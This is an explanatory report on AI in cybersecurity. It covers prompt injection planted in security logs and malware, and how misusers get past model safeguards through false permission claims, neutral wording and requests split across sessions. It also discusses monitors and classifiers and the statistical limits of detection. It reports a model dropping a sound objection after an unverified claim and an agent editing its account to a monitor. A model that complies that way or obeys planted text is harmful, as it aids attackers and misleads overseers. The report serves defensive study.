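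Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, also found that false claims worked better than direct instructions. They gave GPT-4o-mini synthetic logs, with 120 malicious records in each test. Direct instructions never got a malicious record labelled harmless, while false claims of authority succeeded 68% of the time. That rate fell to 15% when the researchers marked each field as untrusted data. Summaries were more vulnerable than labels. One kind of planted text led the model to omit or play down the attack in 96% of its summaries, and in 38% when it had to follow a fixed template. An analyst who reads only the summary might therefore miss the attack.

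Planted instructions still work against some models. In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three models in commercial use and report an average success rate of 83.4% without defences. Combining several defences cut successful attacks by 90.4%, but 8.4% of attacks still worked. They counted causing false alarms and leaking information as successes, as well as hiding an attack. Canale's models also had a warning about untrusted fields from the start. These differences may explain much of the gap between the two studies' results, but a security team would still be unwise to assume that its model ignores planted instructions.

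### Why marking text as data is not enough

A model instructed to treat log fields as data is not supposed to obey them, but it still has to judge whether they are true. For example, a log note that describes an action as scheduled maintenance contains no instructions, and the model must decide how much weight to give it as evidence.

Ignoring all such notes would be a mistake, because honest employees write them too, and a note can be useful evidence that an alert is harmless. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 of 1,000 alerts are attacks, and that 60% of the harmless alerts but only 10% of the attacks come with a note about maintenance. Then 480 harmless alerts and 20 attacks have a note, so an alert with a note has a 4% chance (20 ÷ 500) of being an attack, compared with 20% for alerts in general.

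Once attackers learn this and always leave a note, 480 harmless alerts and 200 attacks have one, and the chance that an alert with a note is an attack rises to 200 ÷ 680, or about 29%. The note is now slight evidence of an attack. A model that still treats it as a sign of harmless activity will close the wrong alerts, even if it follows its instructions about untrusted data perfectly.

A second record that the attacker could not write would help. If a note refers to approved work, software can look for the approval in a register that the note's writer can't edit. The background in Canale's test included whether an employee was on call, which allows a check of this kind, but it didn't include a list of approved work. Pandey and Bhujang recommend tracking where each field came from and requiring the model to cite the fields that support a harmless verdict. A program could then keep an alert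 open if an attacker might have written all the cited fields.

### Limiting what the model may close

*REFINE* (2026), a paper on triage in large companies, observes that a false alarm left open merely stays in the analysts' queue, while a missed attack may let an intruder keep working. The system it describes closes more alerts automatically only as long as it misses none of the high-risk ones. This condition is sensible, but a company can test it only on attacks it already knows about.

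Canale first used fixed rules to decide which alerts the model may close. Rare and severe signals, such as a program escaping from its isolated container, go straight to analysts, as does any alert with a risk of 0.9 or more. The model reads the rest and can close one only if it rates the alert harmless with at least 0.9 confidence. Under the formula above, four signals with a weight of 0.5 each would bring the risk to about 0.94, so the alert would go to an analyst. A cover story has little effect on the risk score, which does not depend on how plausible an explanation sounds.

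In the first experiment, the limits on risk and confidence alone recovered 6 of the 17 attacks that flash-lite had lost, and added 4.6 false alarms a day. For the full system, Canale also improved the detection stage. It links people, devices, services and data that appear together in events, and a signal about one of them also counts toward its neighbours at 40% of its weight. In a separate test with a budget of ten false alarms a day, these links raised recall from 62% to 81% for attacks that crossed several parts of the company, but only from 63% to 66% for attacks confined to one part. With the links, one attack also tends to raise alerts about several people or machines, so an intruder has to get every alert closed.

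Canale ran the full system with Gemini 4 on three simulated two-day periods, and on three more generated after the design was final.

| | First three periods | Three fresh periods |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 209 | 216 |
| Found by the detection stage | 127 (61%) | 128 (59%) |
| Found, and left for the model to decide | 25 | 23 |
| Lost because of the model | 0 | 4 |
| Reached analysts | 127 (61%) | 124 (57%) |
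| False alarms a day, before and after the model | 17.8 and 5.8 | 20.0 and 5.8 |

In the first three periods, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. The attacker that wrote cover stories tried to hide seven attacks. In two cases, it persuaded the model to close the alert it had targeted, but another alert for the same attack stayed open.

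A perfect score on so few cases is weak evidence, because a model that lost 11% of the attacks left to it would still lose none out of 25 about one time in twenty. Cover stories with a 35% success rate would also fail in all seven attempts about one time in twenty. The four losses in the fresh periods confirm that the first result was partly luck. Across all six periods, the model lost 4 of the 48 attacks it decided, or about 8%.

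A breakdown in Canale's study shows that the detection stage had a larger effect than the fixed policy, which Canale credits in the conclusion. In one period, 37% of all attacks reached analysts when Gemini 4 worked with the original detection stage, and 67% did with the improved one, at the same 3.3 false alarms a day. Over the first three periods, the limits on risk and confidence let only four more attacks reach analysts and added 2.5 false alarms a day. The model's contribution was also modest. Without it, the improved detection stage could have passed practically the same attacks to analysts within ten false alarms a day, using a threshold chosen in hindsight, compared with 5.8 with the model.

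The system did far worse on unfamiliar attacks. Canale had tuned the detection rules on 16 of the 26 attack types and written the other ten afterwards. In the first three periods, the system found 113 of 128 attacks of familiar types (88%) but only 14 of 81 attacks of new types (17%). Most of the new attacks never produced an alert for the language model to read, so the model didn't cause this gap, and a policy that limits the model can't recover those attacks.

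The simulation probably makes the detection stage look better than it would in practice in other ways too. Every part of the company keeps complete logs, including all the records that link people to devices. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a single source without those links, Canale's detectors found the activity of hired attackers only once when limited to 100 false alarms a day. The simulated company also faces about 49 attacks a day, far more than any real organisation with 200 employees. With so many real attacks in the queue, the analysts' time looks better spent than it would be elsewhere. The losses caused by the model are harder to blame on the simulation, because they occurred even though the model had complete records.

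### Training a model for triage

A company that can't send its logs to an outside provider might train a small model of its own. Canale did this with Qwen3-4B, a model with downloadable weights, training it first on correct answers and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards good verdicts. The main part of the reward was as follows:

| | Harmless alert | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Close the alert | +1 | −1 |
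| Send it for review | 0 | +0.5 |

If the chance of an attack is p, the average reward is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p for closing the alert and 0.5p for sending it for review. Closing has the higher average reward whenever p is below 0.4. A model that maximizes this reward will close an alert that it thinks has a 35% chance of being a real attack, which few security teams would want.

Canale tested models on attack types that they had not seen in training. After one round of training on correct answers, the model wrongly closed 36% of these attack alerts. Adding reinforcement learning raised this to between 43% and 86% across six runs, while adding a second round of correct answers instead lowered it to 13%. The reward used in reinforcement learning may explain the difference, but Canale could not confirm this. Raising the penalty for closing an attack alert from 1 to 5 helped in one run but not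 in another. When training covered every attack type, reinforcement learning reduced wrongful closures from 27% to 16%, so testing only on familiar attacks would have made reinforcement learning look like an improvement.

These small models also gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, because every example in their training data had that value. As a result, the rule requiring a confidence of at least 0.9 didn't block any answers. In the full system, the model with one round of training missed 15 of the 25 attacks that reached it. The model with two rounds missed none but left 10.2 false alarms a day, compared with 5.8 for Gemini 4.

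### Text planted in malware

Attackers already write text for AI analysts to read. In August 2026 the security company ESET described a malicious script from UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group that usually targets transport and energy organisations. The script was designed to download and install further malware, and it included a code comment asking for help with making a nuclear weapon (Markovic, 2026, *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*). ESET believes the attackers wanted an AI system to react to that request and stop analysing the rest of the script.

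Unlike a cover story, the comment doesn't make the script look innocent, so it helps the attacker only if the defender treats an unfinished analysis as a clean result. If the defender sends every refusal to a human, the comment draws attention to the file. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, lists preventing a model from reaching any conclusion as one possible effect of text that attackers write into logs.

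It is unclear whether the comment worked against anyone. Juraj Janosik, who leads ESET's work on AI, told Help Net Security that AI analysis needs other layers behind it, including sandboxing (running a suspicious file in isolation). ESET has a commercial interest in such layers, but the point is sound, because a script that downloads malware will do so in a sandbox whatever its comments contain.

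### When an AI agent writes the explanation

An intruder in Canale's simulation could write only a few of the fields the model read. A company's own AI agent has much more influence over what its monitor reads, because it chooses the action and writes the explanation.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A monitor that reads only an agent's account can't notice edits like those made by the agent that invented supporters in the institute's July test, but it might if it also compares the account with logs the agent can't edit.

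## How do people misusing AI services make their requests look legitimate?

People who misuse a commercial AI service talk directly to the model whose decision they want to influence, and can give it any reason they like for their request. This is easier than planting a cover story in a company's logs, where an intruder can't be sure that any model will read it.

A user's reason for asking matters most when honest and dishonest people need the same help. A port scanner, for example, is a program that finds openings in a network, which a security team may want to close and a criminal may want to use to break in. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) write that in most other areas of AI safety, few people have a good reason to ask for dangerous detail, so a model that refuses by default does little harm. In cybersecurity, they write, the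 people asking are overwhelmingly developers, students and defenders. All three work at Scale, a company that tests AI models for their developers.

A security test differs from a break-in because the network's owner has permitted it. The service isn't party to that agreement and usually can't see it, so it can't tell from the request alone which one the user is planning, and the user can claim to have permission in one sentence.

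Even a user with a genuine record as a security researcher may be misusing an AI service. Many companies pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who report security flaws. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into.

### Prompt logs from attackers' machines

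Companies that run AI services rarely publish the conversations of people they ban, but AI coding assistants also leave records on the user's computer. In August 2026, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, published an analysis of such logs from machines that attackers had used. The logs came from several assistants, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The attackers had exposed the files online by mistake, as Nick Biasini of Talos explained in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*.

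The researchers found no sophisticated technical tricks for getting past the models' safeguards. Most of what worked falls into three categories:

- **Unverified claims.** Users said that they owned the system in question, or had permission to test it, and the models often accepted this without any check.
- **Neutral wording.** The operators of one automated intrusion toolkit described its tasks in neutral language. Talos found little or no sign that a model had refused any of them, and the operators broke into a series of organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia.
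- **Work spread over sessions.** Each piece looked harmless by itself, so a safeguard that judged requests one at a time had nothing to object to.

In all three, the user controls what the model relies on. The user writes the reason, chooses the words, and decides when one session ends and the next begins. The service may have a record of the earlier sessions, but that doesn't help a model that starts each session without that record.

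Talos concluded that the safeguards "did not provide much protection". That fairly describes the logs, but they aren't evidence of how often such attempts succeed. Talos could study only people careless enough to expose their files, and nobody knows how many others tried. An attacker refused at the first request would also leave a short log or none, while one who worked for weeks with a model that complied would leave a long one. The collection therefore probably overstates how often models comply. It may also understate attackers' skill, because the most careful ones are missing from it.

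### One claim that reversed a correct judgement

In one set of logs, a model changed its position. A bulk-mail operator wanted to send messages presented as account updates to tens of millions of old email addresses to find out which still worked, and asked the model whether this was legal.

The model's first answer was sound. It distinguished between a company cleaning up its own subscriber list and one writing to strangers, pointed out that people on one of the lists had never signed up for the operator's website, and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When the operator argued about the law, the model conceded the general point but kept its main objection, that the messages implied a relationship that might not exist.

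The operator then claimed, without evidence, that the addresses belonged to former users of the website. The model reversed its assessment and concluded that "the ethical question evaporates". The lists carried the names of unrelated businesses, which didn't fit the operator's claim, but the model suggested that these were only internal labels, an explanation the operator had never given.

Elsewhere in the same project, the operator had described the lists as separate audiences, one of them 20 million customers of a shopping service. A monitor could therefore have found the contradiction by comparing the claim with the rest of the project. A web search would also have helped because, according to Talos, people had complained between 2009 and 2011 that the website collected its visitors' address books and sent invitations to everyone in them.

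### When models objected

Models objected in several of the cases, with mixed results. One user with little programming knowledge asked for a tool that floods a target with traffic, supposedly to test defences on a home network. The model built the basic tool and objected repeatedly only once the project showed signs of controlling other people's devices, which eventually included nearly 2,000 Android televisions.

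In other logs, the model would not test a company's systems unless the user provided a link to a bug bounty programme or a written agreement. In one, it agreed to confirm flaws by reading data but refused to change anything on the live system, whether or not a bounty programme existed. That rule is harder to get around because it doesn't depend on a claim the model can't check. But the same kind of user sometimes got the model to comply just by repeating that the work was for a bug bounty.

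In logs from a Portuguese-speaking tester, the model was just as inconsistent. It refused to attack a live website without written authorisation and declined to build a fake staff form for stealing passwords. In other sessions, it carried out active attacks on a site after a short claim of ownership. Talos could not establish whether the tester was a criminal. Some evidence, including a report in a security company's name, pointed to real consultancy work, but other evidence did not.

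Another user had given the model a detailed file listing which systems a bounty programme allowed people to test, which it excluded and what it paid. The model cooperated, and the user collected more than 40 findings. Talos judged the user to be a legitimate researcher. But the user had supplied the file, so unless the model checked it against the programme's own records, it was relying on more of the same kind of evidence as in the worse cases.

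### An espionage campaign presented as a security test

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a much better organised use of the same approach. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group, which it attributes to the Chinese state, using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

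The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was taking part in defensive testing. Their software gave Claude tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation, without the context that would have shown their purpose. Many of the Talos cases combined these two methods on a smaller scale.

Anthropic said it detected the group because its activity was sustained. At its peak, the group made thousands of requests, at a rate of several operations per second. A false job title can't hide that volume, but the volume doesn't prove an attack, because a real security firm could run an AI agent at the same speed. Anthropic didn't publish how much activity it took to trigger detection, or how long the campaign had been running by then. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and notified the affected organisations. It later improved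 its classifiers, the models that sort requests and answers into harmful and harmless, and began work on earlier detection.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compares this group with others that Anthropic caught. It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards or its investigators had identified them. The espionage group received the maximum risk score of 100, but it used 30 distinct attack techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. The median account used 16. A monitor that counted techniques would have ranked the group among dozens of medium-risk users. The group differed from them in how it connected the steps into one largely automatic operation.

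Their risk score is also designed for cases where intent is unclear. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the risk zero. Guru and colleagues instead add three components: the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. As an invented example, suppose each component is scored from 0 to 10. A user who shows no bad intent but gets dangerous working software from the model might score 0, 8 and 7. Multiplying those scores gives 0, while adding them gives 15 out of 30.

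They were thinking of an inexperienced user who produces something dangerous by accident. The same calculation also helps against a cover story, which may reduce the apparent intent to zero but doesn't change what the model produced. But an honest researcher with the same software gets the same 15 points. The study covered only accounts that Anthropic had already banned, so it can't show how many honest users would score as high, or how many attackers the company missed.

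### How the companies found other cases

In November 2025 Google reported an early example of a user who learned from a refusal. The user asked Google's Gemini model to find weaknesses in a system they had already broken into, and Gemini declined to give a detailed answer. The user then claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition and got useful help. They kept using this pretext for several weeks. Google disabled the assets linked to the activity and used what it learned to strengthen its classifiers and the model.

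Anthropic saw similar behaviour from a Russian-speaking user who ran an influence operation in the Central African Republic through a local radio station. The user asked Claude to score the station's staff by criteria that included political loyalty. When Claude flagged the political element, the user gave it a neutral label and kept the scoring. But Claude refused the most dangerous request, to name real people as militants so that the authorities would act against them. Anthropic first identified the network through a tip from outside investigators tracking the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation.

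Tips and public evidence matter because much of the work such users request is ordinary office work. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned accounts behind one Russian and one Iranian influence operation. The Russian users reached ChatGPT through VPNs because OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia. They mainly used it to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

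A request to edit a work report can look harmless even when the report describes a covert operation. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had refused to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same person had also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI concluded from its evidence that the effort was large and sustained. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers another network, whose users had ChatGPT polish reports that revealed their security precautions.

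In two other recent OpenAI cases, evidence from beyond a single conversation helped show what the accounts were for. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how a lead from WhatsApp prompted an investigation of a Cambodian network that ran romance and investment scams. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a website with copied academic work and to users who had disguised their Russian origins.

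Each company sees only part of what its users do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages. Google can also draw on the work of Mandiant, a firm it owns that companies hire to investigate break-ins. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combined Mandiant's investigations with evidence from Gemini. The November edition reported that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to groups of AI agents that work on their own. If so, a monitor will probably read fewer explanations typed by a person and more instructions that one program writes for another.

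All these reports describe operations that the companies caught. Anthropic says outright that it chose the most notable cases rather than typical ones.

### Reading the answer together with the request

A service can respond by checking more than one message at a time. At a minimum, it can read the model's answer alongside the user's question, since an answer may look harmless on its own.

Anthropic's earlier safeguard, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) replaces the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer in the context of the whole conversation. It checks the text in small batches as the model generates it, so it can stop an answer partway through. The researchers set its threshold so that it refused 0.1% of requests in WildChat,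 a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then had people try to defeat it.

| | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 |

The failure rate fell by about half, which suggests an improvement, but there were too few failures to establish its size. At the earlier system's rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four failures, and chance alone would reduce that to two or fewer about one time in five. The testers may also have tried different things the second time.

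On a service with ten million harmless requests a day, a refusal rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 wrongful refusals. People who work in sensitive fields would get many more of these than the average suggests. In the 2025 study, the model itself refused 3.6% of users' questions about chemistry, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%.

An exchange classifier reduces privacy only slightly further, since it needs only the current conversation. It also relies less on the user's stated reason, because it checks the answer the model is about to give. This works well for answers that hardly anyone should have, but less well for a port scanner, because attackers and legitimate users would get the same answer.

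### Adding up evidence

A monitor that follows a whole conversation can combine signs that would be too weak to act on separately. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is an intruder, and that a certain kind of mildly suspicious message is three times as common from intruders as from other users. If the messages are independent pieces of evidence, each one triples the odds that the user is an intruder. The odds after n such messages are

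3ⁿ ÷ 10,000

| Suspicious messages the monitor can see | Chance that the user is an intruder |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 0.09% |
| 4 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 40% |

No service would act on one of these messages alone, but after eight it would have good reason to look more closely. If the monitor sees only two of the eight because the rest are in other sessions, the chance of misuse appears to be 0.09%, and the user doesn't stand out from other users.

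The calculation also shows that this approach fails when a security tester sends suspicious messages as often as an intruder does. A tester's messages are not independent, because someone who asks one question about break-ins is likely to ask several more. At equal rates, each message multiplies the odds between the two by 1 instead of 3, so eight messages distinguish them no better than one. The monitor then needs a different kind of sign, such as a target that doesn't match the claimed employer.

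One possible warning sign is a user changing their story after a refusal. The users in Google's competition case and in the Central African operation both restated a request that the model had questioned. A monitor needs both versions to detect the change, because the second looks ordinary on its own. But honest users also explain themselves after being wrongly refused, so treating every new explanation as suspicious would penalise them a second time.

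According to research that *TwinGate* (2026) cites, single-message checks miss harmful intent spread over several messages and also wrongly flag legitimate work with many steps. A monitor that remembers earlier messages could therefore, in principle, catch more misuse and raise fewer false alarms. *TwinGate* presents one such defence, which substantially outperformed earlier defences with and without memory in the researchers' tests.

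A monitor that remembers only one conversation is not enough if the relevant messages are spread across several. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026), the service stores past queries and, when a new one arrives, searches for earlier ones that seem to serve the same purpose. A classifier then judges the group as a whole. Ordinary text search would miss many of the matches, so the researchers trained a small language model to group queries by their aim, even when the wording and subject differ.

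Finding related queries intrudes much more on privacy, because the service has to keep what people asked and search it again later, and nearly all of those people have done nothing wrong. If it also searches across accounts, it could use one person's question as evidence when assessing another's. A wrong match could combine harmless questions from several strangers into what looks like one harmful project.

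### Reviewing the account

Account-level review adds information that isn't in the conversation, such as how the user connects and pays, how fast requests arrive, and whether several accounts share infrastructure. Anthropic used shared infrastructure to connect about 70 supposedly independent news websites to one operator, a link that no single article request could have revealed, and traced the operator to a French advertising agency.

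Some attackers avoid suspicion by using someone else's account. An API key is a code that lets a customer's software use an AI service, and thieves look for keys that customers have left exposed. One activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys and mixed the traffic with that of the keys' real owners. In another case, criminals used a company's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. As with stolen browser profiles, the monitor sees a genuine history that belongs to the victim.

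The owner's history can still help the service detect a stolen key. If a shop has used its key only to answer customers' questions, requests to explore somebody's network differ greatly from its usual requests. They would be harder to detect if the key were stolen from a security company, which might make similar requests itself. When the service notices the misuse, it has to disable a key that an honest customer depends on, though most customers would presumably want to know about the theft.

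Wrongly banning someone is more serious than wrongly refusing a request, because the person loses the whole service. Investigators may also need to read private conversations before deciding on a ban. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) is meant to make studying use in bulk less intrusive. It groups similar conversations so that analysts can study the groups instead of reading individual chats.

The researchers used it to check the company's safety classifiers. A language model rated how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5, and they compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, which is fairly strong but leaves about half of the variation between groups unexplained. Groups with high ratings and few flags pointed to possible misses, and groups with low ratings and many flags to possible false alarms. The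 comparison treated the model's ratings as correct, so it will not reveal a conversation whose cover story gets past both the model and the classifiers.

### Testing models with 1,849 misuse prompts

In September 2026, Scale tested six models on 1,849 prompts that people had written to get help with cyberattacks. The prompts covered eight kinds of capability, such as exploiting a flaw or stealing data, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Another language model judged the answers, counting as violations those that were offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on.

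A model with downloadable weights did worst, producing violations on 44% of the prompts (about 810). All the closed models from leading developers stayed below 16%, and the best two were under 1% (at most 18 prompts). Some models therefore refuse nearly all of the requests that others answer.

This is consistent with the Talos logs. Each prompt in Scale's test was a single message, so the test could not measure what happens when a user argues with a model for an hour or spreads the work over several sessions. A low success rate per prompt offers less protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a monitor that tracks the account could detect the failed ones.

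A model that refuses everything would also score well if judged only by its violation rate, so Oathout and colleagues count refusing a legitimate request as a failure too. They write four versions of each topic, with different levels of risk, and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

Their graders score the user's request separately from the model's answer, and they judge the request first because seeing the answer can change how malicious the request looks. They ignore the cover story and score what the user is asking for. They then estimate how much the user would still have to do to cause harm. The same working scanner counts as a medium problem if the user asked to check their own code, but a critical one if the user named a target. In longer conversations, they score the whole exchange, so three partial answers that together form a working tool are scored as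 that tool.

A stricter service may also just lead attackers to use a different one. One user in the Talos logs asked a model for help attacking apps on the messaging service Telegram. When it refused, the user switched to a model without safeguards against such requests, which did the work. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, no provider can review their account or log their requests. Biasini advised companies not to rely on the safeguards in AI models and to monitor what AI agents do on company networks.

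## How should a detector be judged if some attackers will look normal?

A detector can miss an attack because its makers designed it badly, or because nothing it observes distinguishes the attack from normal behaviour. Better engineering cures bad design, but it can't help when a thief's logins look exactly like the customer's. If the two look similar but not identical, a simple inequality limits what any detector can achieve:

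recall ≤ false-alarm rate + total variation distance

The total variation distance measures how different attacks and normal events look to the monitor. Any set of observations, such as all logins at night, contains some share of the attacks and some share of the normal events. The distance is the largest difference between these two shares across all possible sets. It is 0 if attacks and normal events look the same, and 1 if they never look alike.

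The limit follows from this definition. A detector flags some set of observations. Its recall is the share of attacks that fall in that set, and its false-alarm rate is the share of normal events that do, so the two can't differ by more than the distance. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) used the limit to argue that AI-written text becomes harder to detect as it comes to resemble human writing. The same mathematics applies to detecting fraud and intrusions.

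With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a distance of 0.02, recall can't exceed 0.1% + 2% = 2.1%, whatever method the detector uses. It may be much lower. Suppose that a monitor sees only the time of each login (the figures are invented):

| Time of login | Customers | Thieves |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 70% | 69% |
| Evening | 25% | 24% |
| Night | 5% | 7% |

If 7% of thieves and 5% of customers log in at night, the distance between the two groups is 0.02. A monitor that flags every night login has a recall of 7% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. To lower the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, it can flag only one in fifty night logins, which reduces its recall to 0.14%. At that false-alarm rate, recall could approach the limit of 2.1% (0.1% plus the distance) only if about 2% of thieves did something that customers never do.

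The gap between the limit and the best possible result can be just as wide in real problems. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD*, studied how well someone can tell from a trained AI model whether its training data included a particular record. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a distance of 0.10, the limit on recall is 10.1%, but the best possible test in their setting reaches only 0.22% to 0.24%.

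Honest people also differ from one another, which makes the trade-off worse. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) illustrates this with a university detector for AI-written essays. In the example, 10% of students write so much like an AI that the distance between their essays and its output is only 0.05. A detector that catches 80% of AI-written essays must wrongly flag at least 75% of the honest essays by those students, or 7.5% of all honest essays. If no student may face more than a 1% risk of a false accusation, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI-written essays. A bank would have the same difficulty with customers who travel constantly and often change phones.

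A defender can't easily measure the distance, but can estimate a lower bound by training a classifier on equal numbers of attacks and normal events. If the classifier is right 75% of the time on new examples, the distance is at least 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. But as Garland points out, a low score doesn't show that the distance is small, because a better classifier might score higher.

### More observations and new signals

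A monitor that can wait for more evidence has a higher limit on recall. In response to the pessimistic argument about AI-written text, *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) showed that enough independent samples can separate even very similar sources. Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, gives a simple bound: the distance over several independent observations is at most the sum of their separate distances. Thirty independent logins with a distance of 0.02 each therefore have a combined distance of at most 0.6, which raises the cap on recall from 2.1% to 60.1%.

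That figure is an upper limit. Kontorovich also gives a tighter rule, under which two distances a and b combine to at most a + b − ab. Applying it to all thirty logins lowers the limit to about 45.6%. How close a detector can get to that limit depends on what kind of difference the 0.02 reflects.

Suppose thieves make a mistake in 2% of their logins that customers never make. A monitor that flags this mistake will catch about 45% of thieves within 30 logins (1 − 0.98³⁰), with no false alarms. Now suppose the only difference is that thieves open a certain menu in 51% of their logins and customers in 49%. The distance for each login is still 0.02, but the combined distance over 30 logins is at most about 0.11. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the best possible detector would catch about 0.2% of thieves.

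*Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that explains this difference and is accurate to within a constant factor. A strong clue is one that is much more common in attacks than in normal events, or the reverse. The distance grows in proportion to the number of observations when clues are strong, but only with the square root of that number when they are weak, so a monitor relying on weak clues needs a hundred times as many observations to get ten times the distance. By a rule that Garland cites, reliable detection at a distance of 0.02 may take on the order of 1 ÷ 0.02² = 2,500 observations, and a thief would probably have emptied the account before the monitor collected that many.

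These calculations assume the observations are independent, but often they aren't. Thirty logins with the same copied browser profile are closer to one observation than to thirty, because a copy that passes a check once will usually pass it again.

The limit depends only on what the monitor observes, so a defender can raise it by observing something else. Suppose the monitor adds an independent signal for which the distance between attacks and normal events is 0.5. The combined distance is then between 0.5 and 0.02 + 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.51, so the cap on recall rises from 2.1% to just over 50%. A watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that an AI developer adds to a model's text, can have this effect even if the text reads like a person's. Garland advises universities to collect richer evidence, such as drafts and conversations with students, because improving a detector that sees only the final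 essay cannot remove the limit.

### How much damage can an undetected attacker do?

An attacker who knows a detector well may be able to choose an attack that never raises an alarm. Recall against that attacker is zero for every detector, so it can't show which detector is better. Detectors may still differ in how much they force the attacker to limit the harm. For example, a detector that forces a thief to keep each payment below €50 limits the damage more than one that lets the thief take €5,000 at a time.

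In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues proposed measuring this directly. They studied detectors for waterworks, power grids and similar systems. These detectors use a model of the physical process to predict each sensor reading. For example, if a valve is open, the water level in the tank should rise. A large difference between the prediction and the reading may mean somebody is falsifying data.

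Urbina and colleagues compare detectors by the average time between false alarms when nobody is attacking, and by the most that an undetected attacker can change an important quantity, such as the water level, in a given time. They assume that the attacker knows the detector's model, method and threshold, and designs a new attack whenever the threshold changes. Detectors are usually tested by running the same attacks at every threshold.

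They prefer the time between false alarms to the false-alarm rate because the rate means little without knowing how often the detector makes a decision. At a rate of 0.1%, a detector that decides every second raises a false alarm about every 17 minutes, while a detector that decides every hour raises one about every six weeks.

Most of the earlier detectors they reviewed check each step alone. They raise an alarm if the error at that step, meaning the gap between prediction and reading, exceeds a fixed limit, and then forget it. A cumulative-sum detector keeps a running total:

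new total = old total + size of the error − allowance

If the result is negative, the detector sets the total to zero. The allowance is slightly larger than the average error in normal operation, so the total usually stays near zero. The detector raises an alarm when the total exceeds a set level.

Suppose one detector allows an error of up to 1 at each step, and a cumulative-sum detector has an allowance of 0.2 per step and an alarm level of 2. An attacker facing the cumulative-sum detector can use up the 2 units once, and after that can add only 0.2 per step.

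| Steps | Most total deviation, each step checked alone | Most total deviation, cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 202 |

The cumulative sum slows the attacker but doesn't stop the deviation from growing. The comparison would be unfair if one setting caused many more false alarms than the other, so the researchers measured both quantities.

The first experiments took place at a room-sized water treatment plant built for research. A cumulative-sum detector with a linear model of the water's acidity caught every ordinary attack it was tested on, so a conventional test would have measured a recall of 100%. But if the attacker was informed, a linear model couldn't keep the water's pH above 5, the level below which it damages the plant's filters and pipes. The attacker could reach that level in less than three minutes, or in more than five against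 the best of the more detailed models.

In another part of the plant, the attacker tried to make a tank overflow by reporting a water level below the real one. Detectors that checked each step alone could prevent a spill only at thresholds that caused many false alarms. The cumulative sum could prevent one at a threshold that caused a false alarm about every 170 minutes. That estimate comes from eight hours of normal operation, so it rests on only about three false alarms. At that rate, a single tank would produce eight or nine false alarms a day, which could be too many for a plant with a hundred tanks.

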